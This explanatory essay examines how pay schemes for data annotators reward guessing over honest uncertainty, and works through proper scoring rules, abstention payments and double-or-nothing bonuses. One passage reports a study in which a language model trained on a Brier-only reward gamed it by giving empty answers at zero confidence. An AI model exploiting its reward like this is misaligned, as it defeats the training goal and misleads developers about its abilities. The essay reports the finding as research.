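# Paying annotators for honest uncertainty instead of forced guesses

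## Why do annotators guess when they are unsure?

Annotators, or raters, add labels, scores or corrections to data so that developers can use it to train or test computer systems. They might mark the pedestrians in a photograph, decide whether a comment is abusive, or judge which of two chatbot replies is better. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides this work into labelling, evaluation and production (writing new material such as captions). Guessing is mostly a problem in labelling and evaluation, where raters pick from a fixed list of options. Many of these lists have no "I'm not sure" option, which makes the task a forced choice.

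Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant method for using human judgments to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. Raters rank several outputs of the model. Where several raters ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how raters would score any output, and finally adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This process treats a ranking made by coin flip the same as one based on ten years of medical practice. Testing has the same weakness. Harvey and colleagues note that wrong labels in a benchmark obscure how well a model performs.

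Suppose a rater checks whether an AI system's medical answers are correct. One answer says that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner. This is wrong, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The rater half remembers a warning about this and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the answer is wrong. That 60 percent is the rater's confidence in the verdict "incorrect". *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014), a paper on paying crowdworkers, also defines confidence as the probability that a worker believes they have of being right. To abstain is to skip the item or press an "I'm not sure" button.

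Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results, and it can be measured only over many items. A rater who claims 60 percent confidence on 50 verdicts is well calibrated if 30 of them prove right and overconfident if only 20 do. An annotator's confidence may not match their accuracy, which is why *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats confidence and reliability as separate quantities. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which annotators' stated confidence was usually dependable, but it also cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves.

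### What a guess earns

Suppose a rater is paid 20 cents for each medical answer they label. Out of 100 answers, they know the truth about 60 and have no idea about the other 40. If they skip the 40, they earn $12 and the requester (whoever ordered the labels) gets 60 correct labels. If they flip a coin on the 40, they earn $20 and the requester gets 100 labels, about 20 of them wrong. A pharmacist who knew all 100 would also earn $20. Looking up a drug interaction might take five minutes and guessing takes five seconds, but both earn 20 cents.

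Shah and Zhou note that crowdworkers typically earn in proportion to the number of tasks they complete, so they attempt questions they are unsure of, which raises the error rate. They want an incentive-compatible scheme, in which honest reporting gives the worker the highest expected pay, given stated assumptions about what the worker believes and wants. Flat pay does not meet this condition at any level of confidence, because a verdict earns 20 cents whether the worker is 51 or 99 percent sure, and an abstention earns nothing.

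Under a scheme that pays 20 cents for a right verdict, nothing for a wrong one and 14 cents for "I'm not sure", a rater who is 60 percent confident in the warfarin verdict would earn 12 cents on average by giving it, and so does better to abstain. At 90 percent confidence, the average rises to 18 cents and the rater should answer. The threshold is 70 percent, where both choices pay the same on average. However, the requester has to know the right answer to at least some of the items to run this scheme.

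This all assumes that raters care only about money, but many presumably care about the work too. Flat pay doesn't force them to guess, though it gives them no financial reason not to. A decent argument for it is that nobody loses wages over a badly written question. *ReportLogic* (2026), a dataset for judging the logic of AI-written research reports, used 25 annotators who all had at least a master's degree. The researchers fixed their pay in advance, whatever labels they gave.

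Time limits undo much of the benefit that hourly pay should bring by letting raters abstain at no direct cost. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. About 69 percent had to meet average times per task, and more than half of those felt the times were often too short for accurate work. One worker described getting five minutes' pay to review a video that could run for three hours. The survey recruited through social media and worker networks, so it may over-represent people with grievances, but better-credentialed workers tell similar stories. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, training a model for a leading AI lab, whose client cut the time per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

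More than 60 percent of raters in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because they had too little time. A skip therefore doesn't always mean the rater was unsure of the answer.

### What the checks reward

Requesters know that some raters guess, and they commonly check for it with gold questions, which are items with known answers hidden among the others. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments on Bangladesh's July uprising, 2 percent of the items were gold. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which hired crowdworkers at $12 an hour, the researchers picked four test questions from items on which earlier raters had agreed very strongly. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) support this kind of choice with a theoretical argument that gold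 questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary items.

Easy gold questions are good at catching people who do not read, but much worse at catching a conscientious rater's guesses on hard items. The medical rater would get all the easy ones right and could flip coins on the remaining 40 undetected. A hard gold question would do better, unless the requester counts "unsure" as a miss. In that case, an honest "unsure" would always fail, while a coin flip would have a 50 percent chance of passing.

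The other common check is agreement with other raters, and here the numbers can turn against an honest rater quite sharply. Suppose the requester accepts a batch only if at least 75 percent of its labels match the majority verdict of other raters. On the 60 answers that the medical rater knows, the majority is right and so is the rater. On the other 40, the majority says "correct" 28 times. Here is what each policy yields if the requester counts "unsure" as a mismatch:

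| What the rater does with the 40 | Labels matching the majority | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| Says "unsure" | 60 of 100 | fails |
| Flips a coin | about 80 of 100 | usually passes |
| Always says "correct" | 88 of 100 | passes |

So raters do better on this check by guessing than by admitting they are unsure, and better by guessing what other people will say than by guessing at random. The scoring convention is at fault. If the requester left the "unsure" items out of the count, the honest rater would match on 60 out of 60. It is hard to establish how many requesters do this because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, many papers do not describe their annotation process at all.

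Projects respond to failed checks in different ways. The Bangladesh study paused annotators whose agreement fell too low, retrained them on the ambiguous cases and let them requalify, which seems sensible. Other projects refuse to pay. Zhang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Harvey and colleagues, found that managers treated low agreement as error and rejected the work of many annotators, although widespread disagreement more likely points to a bad question. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, US crowdsourcing platforms generally pay on submission, while Chinese platforms often pay only once the work has met a preset standard, terms under which the honest batch in the table would earn nothing.

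A rejection can also disqualify a worker from future tasks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, for example, admitted only workers with approval ratings of 95 percent or more. Of the workers that AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed, 31 percent had been suspended, and only 14 percent found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A rater in that position has good reason to avoid an answer that might count as a failure.

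### What "unsure" can mean

An "I'm not sure" button would let the rater be honest, but a press of it can stand for quite different things.

The rater may lack knowledge. The warfarin answer is wrong, and a pharmacist would see that at once, so it is useful to pass the item to one. Or the item may be ambiguous. If the user had asked "Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?" without naming the tablets, a pharmacist could not judge the reply either. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" for instructions that give too little information and "impossibility" for data that contain too little. They separate the two because a requester fixes the first by rewriting the guidelines and the second by repairing or dropping the item. A rater comparing two replies may also know everything relevant and be quite certain that they are equally good.

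HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating AI systems on medical questions, provides evidence that the difference matters. Physicians, usually two per case, judged yes or no whether an AI's response met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that they disagreed on 22.5 percent of 29,511 cases. Other physicians had tagged the kind of uncertainty in the user's question for a subset of these cases. The judges disagreed 28.0 percent of the time when context was missing or the phrasing was unclear. They disagreed 13.4 percent of the time when the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, practically the same as the 13.2 percent for questions with no uncertainty.

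This result matters for agreement checks because a doctor who happened to be given the underspecified questions would disagree with colleagues about twice as often, regardless of skill. It should be given limited weight, though, because the tags account for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and since the physicians faced a forced choice, nobody knows which of them would have said they were unsure.

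Some researchers try to separate an annotator's inability to judge from other kinds of response. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a measure of ambiguity that treats an explicit "can't solve" differently from a vote divided between two categories. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) makes a similar point about GoEmotions, an emotion dataset whose annotators could mark an example as very unclear. They did so in 3,411 of 211,225 rows, about 1.6 percent. This mark means that the annotator could not judge the example, which is different from a missing label or a finding that the text expresses no emotion.

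The warfarin example has a factual answer, but many labeling tasks don't. Liu and colleagues observe that language tasks, unlike image classification, usually have no clearly correct label, because people want different things from a text. What a rater can still be unsure about then depends on the rater's role. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. Raters can be wrong about company policy when their job is to apply it, for example, or about patients when they are predicting which reply most patients would prefer.

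But when raters are asked which of two accurate explanations of diabetes they personally prefer, there is no outside fact they could be missing. The question may still be unclear, or the explanations equally good, but their answers can't be checked against an answer key, so there is nothing to calibrate their confidence against. Coyne therefore thinks agreement scores don't belong where labels are supposed to reflect the range of views in a population.

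### The Gemini skipping rule

In December 2024, a dispute at Google over skipping rating tasks became public. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, employs contractors to rate the responses of Google's Gemini models. Its guidelines had told them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for it. For example, a contractor with no scientific background could skip a niche cardiology question, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*.

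TechCrunch, which had seen the internal guidance, reported that the rule on skipping prompts had changed. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new wording as "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of the information was missing or if harmful content required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the purpose of skipping had been to pass the item to someone better qualified.

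Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording need not affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were to rate only what they understood. This is partly right, because a person who knows no cardiology can tell whether a reply is readable and answers the question. But the value of that person's score for medical accuracy depends on whether anyone reads the note. Google's statement included no figures on how often the notes are read, or on error rates before and after the change.

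The data-worker survey report that the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released on September 30, 2025 criticised the rule change as a risk to accuracy and mentioned no reversal. It also quoted a fact-checker on Google projects who had five minutes per task under close monitoring, and a GlobalLogic worker who described almost no training and a required accuracy of 97 percent. By then, fewer specialists were available to take skipped prompts. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, citing WIRED, describes layoffs that August among GlobalLogic's "super raters", many of whom reportedly held master's degrees or doctorates.

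## Which payments make it best to state one's true confidence?

A requester can ask unsure raters how sure they are instead of letting them skip the item. The rater in the warfarin example would state the probability that the chatbot's answer is incorrect, and the requester would pay according to that probability and whether the answer is in fact incorrect. Statisticians call this kind of payment formula a scoring rule, and they call it proper if raters maximise their expected payment by stating the probability they actually believe.

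Flat pay technically passes this test, because a rater who gets 20 cents whatever confidence they state gains nothing by lying. The useful rules are strictly proper, which means that any false report lowers the rater's expected pay.

### Linear pay

The obvious formula, which pays in proportion to the probability that the rater gave to the truth, rewards raters for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose 20 cents are at stake and the rater is 70 percent sure that the warfarin answer is incorrect. Stating 70 percent earns 14 cents if the answer is incorrect and 6 cents if it is correct, an average of 11.6 cents. Stating 100 percent earns 20 cents or nothing, an average of 14 cents. Each extra percentage point adds 0.2 cents in the case the rater thinks more likely and subtracts 0.2 cents in the other, so the rater always earns the most on average by stating 100 percent.

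Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who thinks sun is 70 percent likely, cloud 20 and rain 10. If the score is the probability given to the actual weather, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.54, while a forecast of certain sunshine has 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that this formula also fails to reward honesty for quantities on a continuous scale. A requester who paid this way would receive mostly 0s and 100s, and might conclude that the raters were wildly overconfident when they had only given the answers that paid best.

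### The quadratic rule

The best-known repair is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It subtracts the square of the error. If the rater states probability q that the answer is incorrect, they receive 1 − (1 − q)² of the stake when it is incorrect and 1 − q² when it is correct. A rater who really believes the probability is p therefore expects

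p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The rater controls only q, which appears only in the last term. That term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the expected payment is highest when the rater states their true confidence. If q differs from p by d, the expected payment falls by d² times the stake. With 20 cents at stake, a rater who is 70 percent confident expects 15.8 cents for stating 70 percent and 14 cents for stating 100 percent.

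The quadratic rule can stop raters from claiming certainty they don't have, but it gives them little reason to be exact, because small misreports cost them almost nothing. Stating 60 percent instead of 70 lowers a rater's expected pay by 0.1², or 1 percent, of the stake, which is a fifth of a cent. A rater who labels 1,000 items at a true confidence of 80 percent expects $168 if honest and $166 if they state 70 percent every time. If telling 70 from 80 takes five seconds of thought per item, the rater earns about $1.44 an hour for that effort. Raising the stake increases the loss in dollars, but the loss is still 1 percent of the stake, and the requester pays more for every item.

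### The logarithmic rule and the general recipe

The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability the rater gave to the truth. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting its slope to zero again gives q = p. The rule differs from the quadratic rule mainly at the extremes. A rater who gives the truth a probability of 1 percent scores −4.6, and one who gives it zero scores minus infinity. Neyman recommends the logarithmic rule when the requester cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. It might suit a search for rare but dangerous medical advice.

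Nobody can collect an infinite debt from a crowdworker, so the requester has to adjust the scale. Adding a constant to a proper rule, or multiplying it by a positive number, keeps it proper, because this doesn't change which report has the highest expectation. Brier's original score is a penalty, and the quadratic payments above already include a shift that makes zero the worst outcome. When the rater spreads probability over several options, the usual formula adds up the squared errors and can fall to −2, so the requester adds 2. No constant can rescue the logarithmic rule unless the requester also restricts reports, for instance to between 1 and 99 percent. With that cap, and with each rule scaled to pay between 0 and 20 cents, a rater who believes 70 percent expects the following:

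| Stated probability | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0¢ | 15.0¢ | 17.0¢ |
| 60% | 10.8¢ | 15.6¢ | 17.3¢ |
| 70% | 11.6¢ | 15.8¢ | 17.4¢ |
| 80% | 12.4¢ | 15.6¢ | 17.3¢ |
| 99% | 13.9¢ | 14.1¢ | 14.0¢ |

A drawback of keeping pay above zero is that someone who never reads the items and always states 50 percent still earns 15 cents per item under the quadratic rule and 17 cents under the capped logarithmic rule.

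There are infinitely many other proper rules, and one construction produces them all. According to the 2025 review *Proper scoring rules for estimation*, McCarthy gave a general characterisation in 1956 for questions with finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery later completed the theory. Most people now meet it in the form Savage gave in his 1971 account of subjective probability.

The requester first chooses a curve G(p), the average pay for an honest rater with belief p. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at 50 percent and rises to the full stake at 0 and 100 percent. When a rater states q, the requester sets the payments using the tangent to the curve at q. If the event is true, the rater gets the tangent's height at p = 1, which is G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q), where G′ is the slope of the curve. If it is false, the rater gets the tangent's height at p = 0,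 which is G(q) − qG′(q).

The rater's expected pay is then the height of the line at their true belief p. If the curve is strictly convex (it bends upwards everywhere), the line touches it at q and runs below it everywhere else. So the rater maximizes their expected pay only by stating p, and a misreport loses them the gap between the curve and the line at p. Gneiting and Raftery also prove the converse, that every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve in this way, apart from some technical exceptions.

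The construction also explains why the flat payoff near the truth is so hard to remove. Any smooth curve stays close to its tangent around the point where they touch, so small misreports always reduce expected pay only slightly. A requester can bend the curve more sharply at some confidence levels, but because pay has an upper limit, the curve must then be straighter at others. On the 20-cent scale, the capped logarithmic rule is less than half as sensitive as the quadratic rule to small misreports around 50 percent confidence, and more than five times as sensitive around 98 percent.

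### Raters who dislike risk

These proofs assume that the rater wants the highest average pay. Many people would accept a lower average in return for less risk, and under the quadratic rule they can do this by moving their report towards 50 percent.

This matters little when each item is worth 20 cents, because luck evens out over hundreds of items. But a requester may know the truth about only two items in a batch of 100, and would then have to put $10 on each of these gold questions to keep the same average incentive. A rater who honestly states 70 percent on one of them gets $9.10 if right and $5.10 if wrong. Stating 60 percent narrows this to $8.40 or $6.40 and lowers the average by only 10 cents, and stating 50 percent guarantees $7.50. If a rater's satisfaction from money grows with its square root, a common textbook assumption, their best report is about 65 percent, which the requester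 would read as underconfidence.

In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2009) avoid the problem by paying raters in chances to win a fixed prize. The rater states a probability, and the requester calculates the squared error as before. A computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the rater wins the prize if the error is smaller than that number, so the chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error. For the 70 percent rater, an honest report wins 91 percent of the time if the rater's judgment is right and 51 percent if it is wrong, or 79 percent overall. Stating 60 percent lowers the overall chance to 78 percent.

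This works because only two payments are possible, $10 or nothing. The rater can't trade a large payment for a safe medium-sized one, so anybody who prefers $10 to nothing should want the best chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk. Hossain and Okui credit the intuition to Roth and Malouf, who in 1979 suggested paying experimental subjects in lottery tickets. Hossain and Okui also show that the rule still works under several departures from standard theory. Under prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, it works if the rater doesn't regard losing the draw as a gain.

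One of the two remaining assumptions is that the prize is worth the same to the rater whichever way the facts turn out. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes this as the only assumption the binarized rule requires for truth-telling. It can easily fail in annotation. A worker who expects a suspension after a wrong verdict may need the money more in that case, and so has a reason to state less confidence than they feel. Hossain and Okui point to an earlier proof that no scoring rule can solve this problem without full knowledge of what the person values.

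The other assumption is that raters can combine the probabilities, which is a lot to ask. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of someone whose true probability is 80 percent. Stating 80 gives a 96 percent chance of the prize if the event happens and 36 percent if it doesn't. Stating 70 changes these to 91 and 51. This lowers the overall chance from 84 to 83 percent, but raters have to do the full calculation to see that, because losing 5 points to gain 15 looks attractive. The binarized rule removes the effect of risk aversion, but its payoff is just as flat near the truth as the quadratic rule's.

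In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Hossain and Okui found that people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) found the same when each person faced only one of the two rules. These comparisons between rules don't show whether people report more honestly when they can see the payoffs.

### Paying for an answer and a confidence together

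In all these cases, the rater states the probability of a fact they can't influence, so the added constant can differ between outcomes, as the formulas in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) allow. For example, a requester could pay 5 cents extra whenever a chatbot answer turns out to be incorrect, and raters would have no reason to change their reports.

Many tasks, however, ask for both an answer and the rater's confidence in it. If the requester applies the quadratic rule to the stated confidence alone, raters can earn more by choosing an answer they know is wrong. Suppose a chatbot's reply has four sentences, exactly one of which contains an error, and the rater has to point to it and state how sure they are. The first sentence is "Thank you for your question." The rater is 50 percent sure that the error is in the third. Pointing to the third sentence at 50 percent confidence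 earns 15 cents on average. Pointing to the first at 0 percent earns the full 20 cents with certainty, because the rater has correctly predicted that this answer is wrong.

The loophole does no harm when there are only two options. Answering "correct" with 30 percent confidence gives the same information as answering "incorrect" with 70 percent confidence, and earns the same payment. The loophole matters when there are three or more options, or when raters write their own answers and can always write nonsense.

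Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) solved this problem for training language models, which can exploit the same loophole, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their rule pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier penalty. A rater who honestly reports a probability p of being right expects to earn p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the rater does best to give the answer they think most likely and state their true confidence in it. The greeting now earns 0, and the honest guess at the third sentence earns 0.25 on average.

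The same repair fails for the logarithmic rule. Honest confidence then has an expected value of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a known wrong answer. The table gives the values before any shift to keep pay positive:

| Chance that the chosen answer is right | Quadratic alone | Right-answer payment + Brier penalty | Right-answer payment + logarithm |
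|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (known to be wrong) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the last scheme, anyone less than about 65 percent sure of their best answer would do better to give a deliberately wrong one. Raters who state low confidence get a worse confidence score if their answer is right than if it is wrong. To prevent this problem in general, the payment for a right answer has to cover the difference. The difference is never more than 1 for the Brier score, but for the logarithmic score it grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, so no fixed payment is always enough.

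In practice a requester could still use the logarithmic score. If reports must lie between 1 and 99 percent, a right-answer payment of about 4.6 covers the worst case. A payment of 3 is enough in the four-sentence task, because it makes the greeting tempting only to raters who are less than about 13 percent sure, and a rater's best guess always has at least a 25 percent chance of being right. When the possible answers form a short fixed list, the requester can also avoid the problem by asking for a probability for every option, though this takes more work per item.

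When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier score as its reward, it exploited this loophole by giving empty or trivial answers at zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. The same happened under the logarithmic scheme in an artificial prediction task that left the model highly uncertain. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the logarithmic scheme caused no collapse, and accuracy was 59.5 percent against 62.1 percent for the Brier version. People face the same incentive, but a human rater has to notice the trick and be willing to use it, whereas training pushes a model towards whatever is rewarded. It still seems unwise to offer a scheme that pays best for a wrong answer, particularly as the repair costs so little.

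### Choosing the rule that best rewards effort

Every proper scoring rule makes it best for raters to state their true confidence, but the rules differ in how much more a rater earns by researching an item first, for example by looking up a drug interaction. This difference matters because a rater who barely reads an item and honestly states 50 percent provides little useful information.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) study this question in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, motivated by peer grading, where students review each other's work and need a reason to do it carefully. In their model, a rater starts with a prior belief and can make an effort to form a better-informed one. The requester has a fixed maximum payment and wants to maximize the gap between the rater's expected pay with and without the effort.

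The best curve G is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the prior. If the prior is 50 percent, this is the ordinary scheme of paying a fixed amount for each right verdict and nothing for a wrong one. The table below shows the extra pay, out of a maximum of 20 cents, for a rater who works from 50 percent to greater confidence in either verdict. The last column is the right-answer payment plus the Brier penalty, shifted and scaled to the same range.

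| Confidence after the effort | Pay per right verdict | Quadratic rule | Right-answer payment + Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0¢ | 0.2¢ | 1.1¢ |
| 70% | 4.0¢ | 0.8¢ | 2.4¢ |
| 90% | 8.0¢ | 3.2¢ | 5.6¢ |
| 100% | 10.0¢ | 5.0¢ | 7.5¢ |

The quadratic rule does worst on the hardest items, where honest work makes annotators only a little more certain. Li and colleagues prove in general that where the best rule gives an incentive of c, as a share of the maximum payment, the quadratic rule may give only c².

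Like flat pay, pay per right verdict gives no reason to state confidence truthfully. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes honesty strictly best again, with almost no loss of incentive. This works in theory, but with so little of the proper rule, a misreport costs the annotator even less than it would under that rule alone. The last column of the table is an equal mixture of the two before it. It keeps more than half of the best possible reward for effort, and a misreport costs half as much as under the pure quadratic rule. This looks like a sensible compromise for a requester who wants both good verdicts and usable confidence.

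The best payments also depend on how often raters expect answers to be wrong. Suppose raters know that only 20 percent of the chatbot's answers are incorrect. If every right verdict pays 20 cents, someone who always says "correct" without reading earns an average of 16 cents per item. Suppose also that after a quick look, the rater would put the chance that the answer is incorrect at 10 percent two-thirds of the time and at 40 percent the rest of the time. The rater would still say "correct" in both cases, so looking would add nothing to their expected pay. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) describes the better rule as a choice between two bets that the rater finds equally attractive before looking. Here the requester would pay 20 cents for rightly calling an answer incorrect and 5 cents for rightly calling one correct. Either verdict would then earn an average of 4 cents without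 reading, and the quick look would add about 1.7 cents.

To set these amounts, the requester needs to know the average share of incorrect answers, which they can estimate from a sample. If they have no idea what it is, the quadratic rule looks much better. Li and colleagues prove that no rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32 times what the quadratic rule guarantees. A factor of 32 is large in money terms, so the result is mainly a reason not to expect another all-purpose rule to solve the problem.

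Neyman, presenting work with Noarov and Weinberg, considers effort that comes in steps, such as consulting one more source at a fixed cost each time. They model this as a coin of unknown bias that a forecaster can flip as often as they like before predicting the next toss. They derive an index that ranks proper rules by the size of the error in the forecaster's final report when flips are cheap, and find the rule with the best index. For a rater who can keep looking things up, this model fits better than an all-or-nothing choice.

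Many annotation tasks ask for several judgments about the same reply. Scoring each judgment and averaging the scores can waste most of the incentive to read carefully. Suppose there are ten yes/no criteria, each with a prior of 50 percent, and careful reading has only a one in ten chance of settling each. If the requester pays 2 cents per right judgment, careful reading adds 1 cent to the rater's expected pay. If the rater may instead choose, after reading, the one criterion on which the whole 20 cents will depend, careful reading adds about 6.5 cents, because there is a 65 percent chance that it settles at least one criterion. Li and colleagues show that this kind of rule can beat averaging by an ever larger factor as the number of criteria grows. However, the other nine judgments earn nothing, so the requester has to trust the rater to report them honestly.

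The best payment design can change if the rater can put effort into some items and neglect others. In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) prove that one of two simple designs always comes within a constant factor of the best. One adds up the scores for the separate items and keeps the total within fixed limits. The other pays the maximum if the reports clear a threshold and nothing otherwise. The second resembles accepting or rejecting whole batches of labels, so that practice can be a reasonable way to reward effort if the requester compares the labels with the truth rather than the majority verdict.

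## How should an "I'm not sure" option be paid?

Scoring rules require a probability for every item, which is more than many requesters need. A requester who plans to send doubtful medical answers to a pharmacist only needs to know which ones the rater is unsure about, and an "I'm not sure" button would be enough for that. The requester then has to decide how much to pay raters for pressing it.

Suppose a right answer earns c, a wrong answer earns w and an abstention earns s. A rater with confidence p expects to earn pc + (1 − p)w by answering. This is more than s when

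p > (s − w)/(c − w).

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is 60 percent if a right answer pays 10 cents, a wrong answer pays nothing and an abstention pays 6 cents.

The threshold depends only on where s falls between w and c. Paying 20 cents for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong one and 16 for "I'm not sure" gives the same threshold but costs 10 cents more per item. Fining raters 5 cents for wrong answers would raise the threshold to 73 percent, but crowdsourcing platforms don't let requesters take money from workers. The threshold also has to be higher than the success rate of a blind guess. On a two-option question, a rater's best guess is always at least 50 percent likely to be right, so paying 5 cents or less for "I'm not sure" would give raters no reason to choose it.

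The requester can apply these payments only to gold questions, which is enough if raters can't tell those questions from the rest. However, adding up the payments lets people earn a lot without doing any work. Someone who presses "I'm not sure" on every item earns 60 percent of the maximum, and someone who flips a coin on two-option questions earns half the maximum on average.

### Double or nothing

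Shah and Zhou multiply the payments instead of adding them. The requester picks a threshold T, a maximum bonus and a number of gold questions, G. The bonus starts at the maximum times T^G. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies it by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

With a threshold of 50 percent, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents. In their instructions for this case, Shah and Zhou tell workers that the reward will double for every correct answer to the three gold questions and become zero if any of those answers is wrong, "so please use the 'I'm not sure' option wisely". Three right answers earn 80 cents, two right answers and a skip earn 40, and two right answers and a wrong one earn nothing.

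To see why honesty pays best, suppose first that every question is gold. If the worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent, the chance of getting all the attempted ones right is the product of the confidences. The expected bonus is therefore

starting bonus × (p₁/T) × (p₂/T) × …,

with one factor for each question the worker answers. A factor is greater than 1 if the confidence is above T and less than 1 if it is below, so the worker does best to answer exactly the questions on which their confidence exceeds T. Each factor also grows with p, which makes it best to give the answer that seems most likely.

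For example, a worker might be 90, 80 and 40 percent sure of their best answers to three multiple-choice questions. Under the 80-cent scheme, answering the first two and skipping the third gives an expected bonus of 10 × 1.8 × 1.6 = 28.8 cents. Answering the third as well multiplies this by 0.8, reducing it to 23 cents. If only three questions out of 20 are gold, the same argument applies to any three the requester might have picked, so the worker doesn't need to know which three are gold.

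### Why one mistake costs everything

Additive pay is also incentive-compatible, so a rule this harsh isn't needed just to make workers honest. Shah and Zhou add a requirement called the no-free-lunch axiom. If a worker attempts at least one gold question and gets every attempted one wrong, the worker must receive the minimum payment. Additive pay violates this requirement, which seems mild because a worker who guesses at random on three two-option questions gets all three wrong only one time in eight. For example, with a threshold of 75 percent and 80 cents divided over three gold questions, a worker who gets one wrong and skips two receives 40 cents instead of the minimum.

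Shah and Zhou prove that double or nothing is the only incentive-compatible scheme that satisfies the axiom. The proof starts from a lemma about a single gold question. Hold the results on the other gold questions fixed, and let R, S and W be the worker's total pay if this question is right, skipped or wrong. Every incentive-compatible scheme must satisfy

T × R + (1 − T) × W = S.

The equation describes a worker whose confidence is exactly T and who should therefore be indifferent between answering and skipping. Indifference only requires the two sides to match on average over the possible results on the other questions, but this must be true for every possible mix of confidence in those other answers. The average difference between the two sides is a polynomial in those confidences. Because it is zero throughout a region, all its coefficients must be zero, so the equation holds for each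 combination of results separately.

Suppose there are three gold questions, the minimum payment is zero and a worker gets the first question wrong. If the worker skips the other two, the pay is zero by the axiom. If the worker answers the second and skips the third, then by the lemma the payments for a right and a wrong second answer have a weighted average of zero. Neither payment can be negative, so both must be zero. Applying the same step to the third question shows that a single wrong answer always reduces the bonus to zero.

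When W is zero, the lemma becomes R = S/T, so a right answer must pay 1/T times as much as a skip. The maximum payment then determines the starting amount. This rules out more lenient schemes, such as cancelling the bonus only when half of the answers are wrong.

The case for the scheme therefore depends heavily on the axiom, which a requester can reject. A careful rater who is 90 percent sure of each of three gold answers will lose the whole bonus 27 percent of the time. A requester who thinks it fair to pay 40 cents for one mistake and two honest skips can use additive pay and still get honest answers.

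### What guessing and skipping earn

The main advantage of multiplicative pay is that it pays little to people who don't try. The table compares the average bonus under the two schemes for a threshold of 75 percent, three two-option gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents. Additive pay gives 26.7 cents for each right answer and 20 cents for each skip. Multiplicative pay starts at 33.75 cents and rises by a third with each right answer.

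| What the worker does | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer at random | 40¢ | 10¢ |
| Skips every question | 60¢ | 33.75¢ |
| Answers every question with 90% confidence | 72¢ | 58.3¢ |

The careful worker earns less than twice as much as the guesser under additive pay and almost six times as much under multiplicative pay. Compared with the worker who skips everything, the careful worker earns only 1.2 times as much under additive pay and 1.7 times as much under multiplicative pay.

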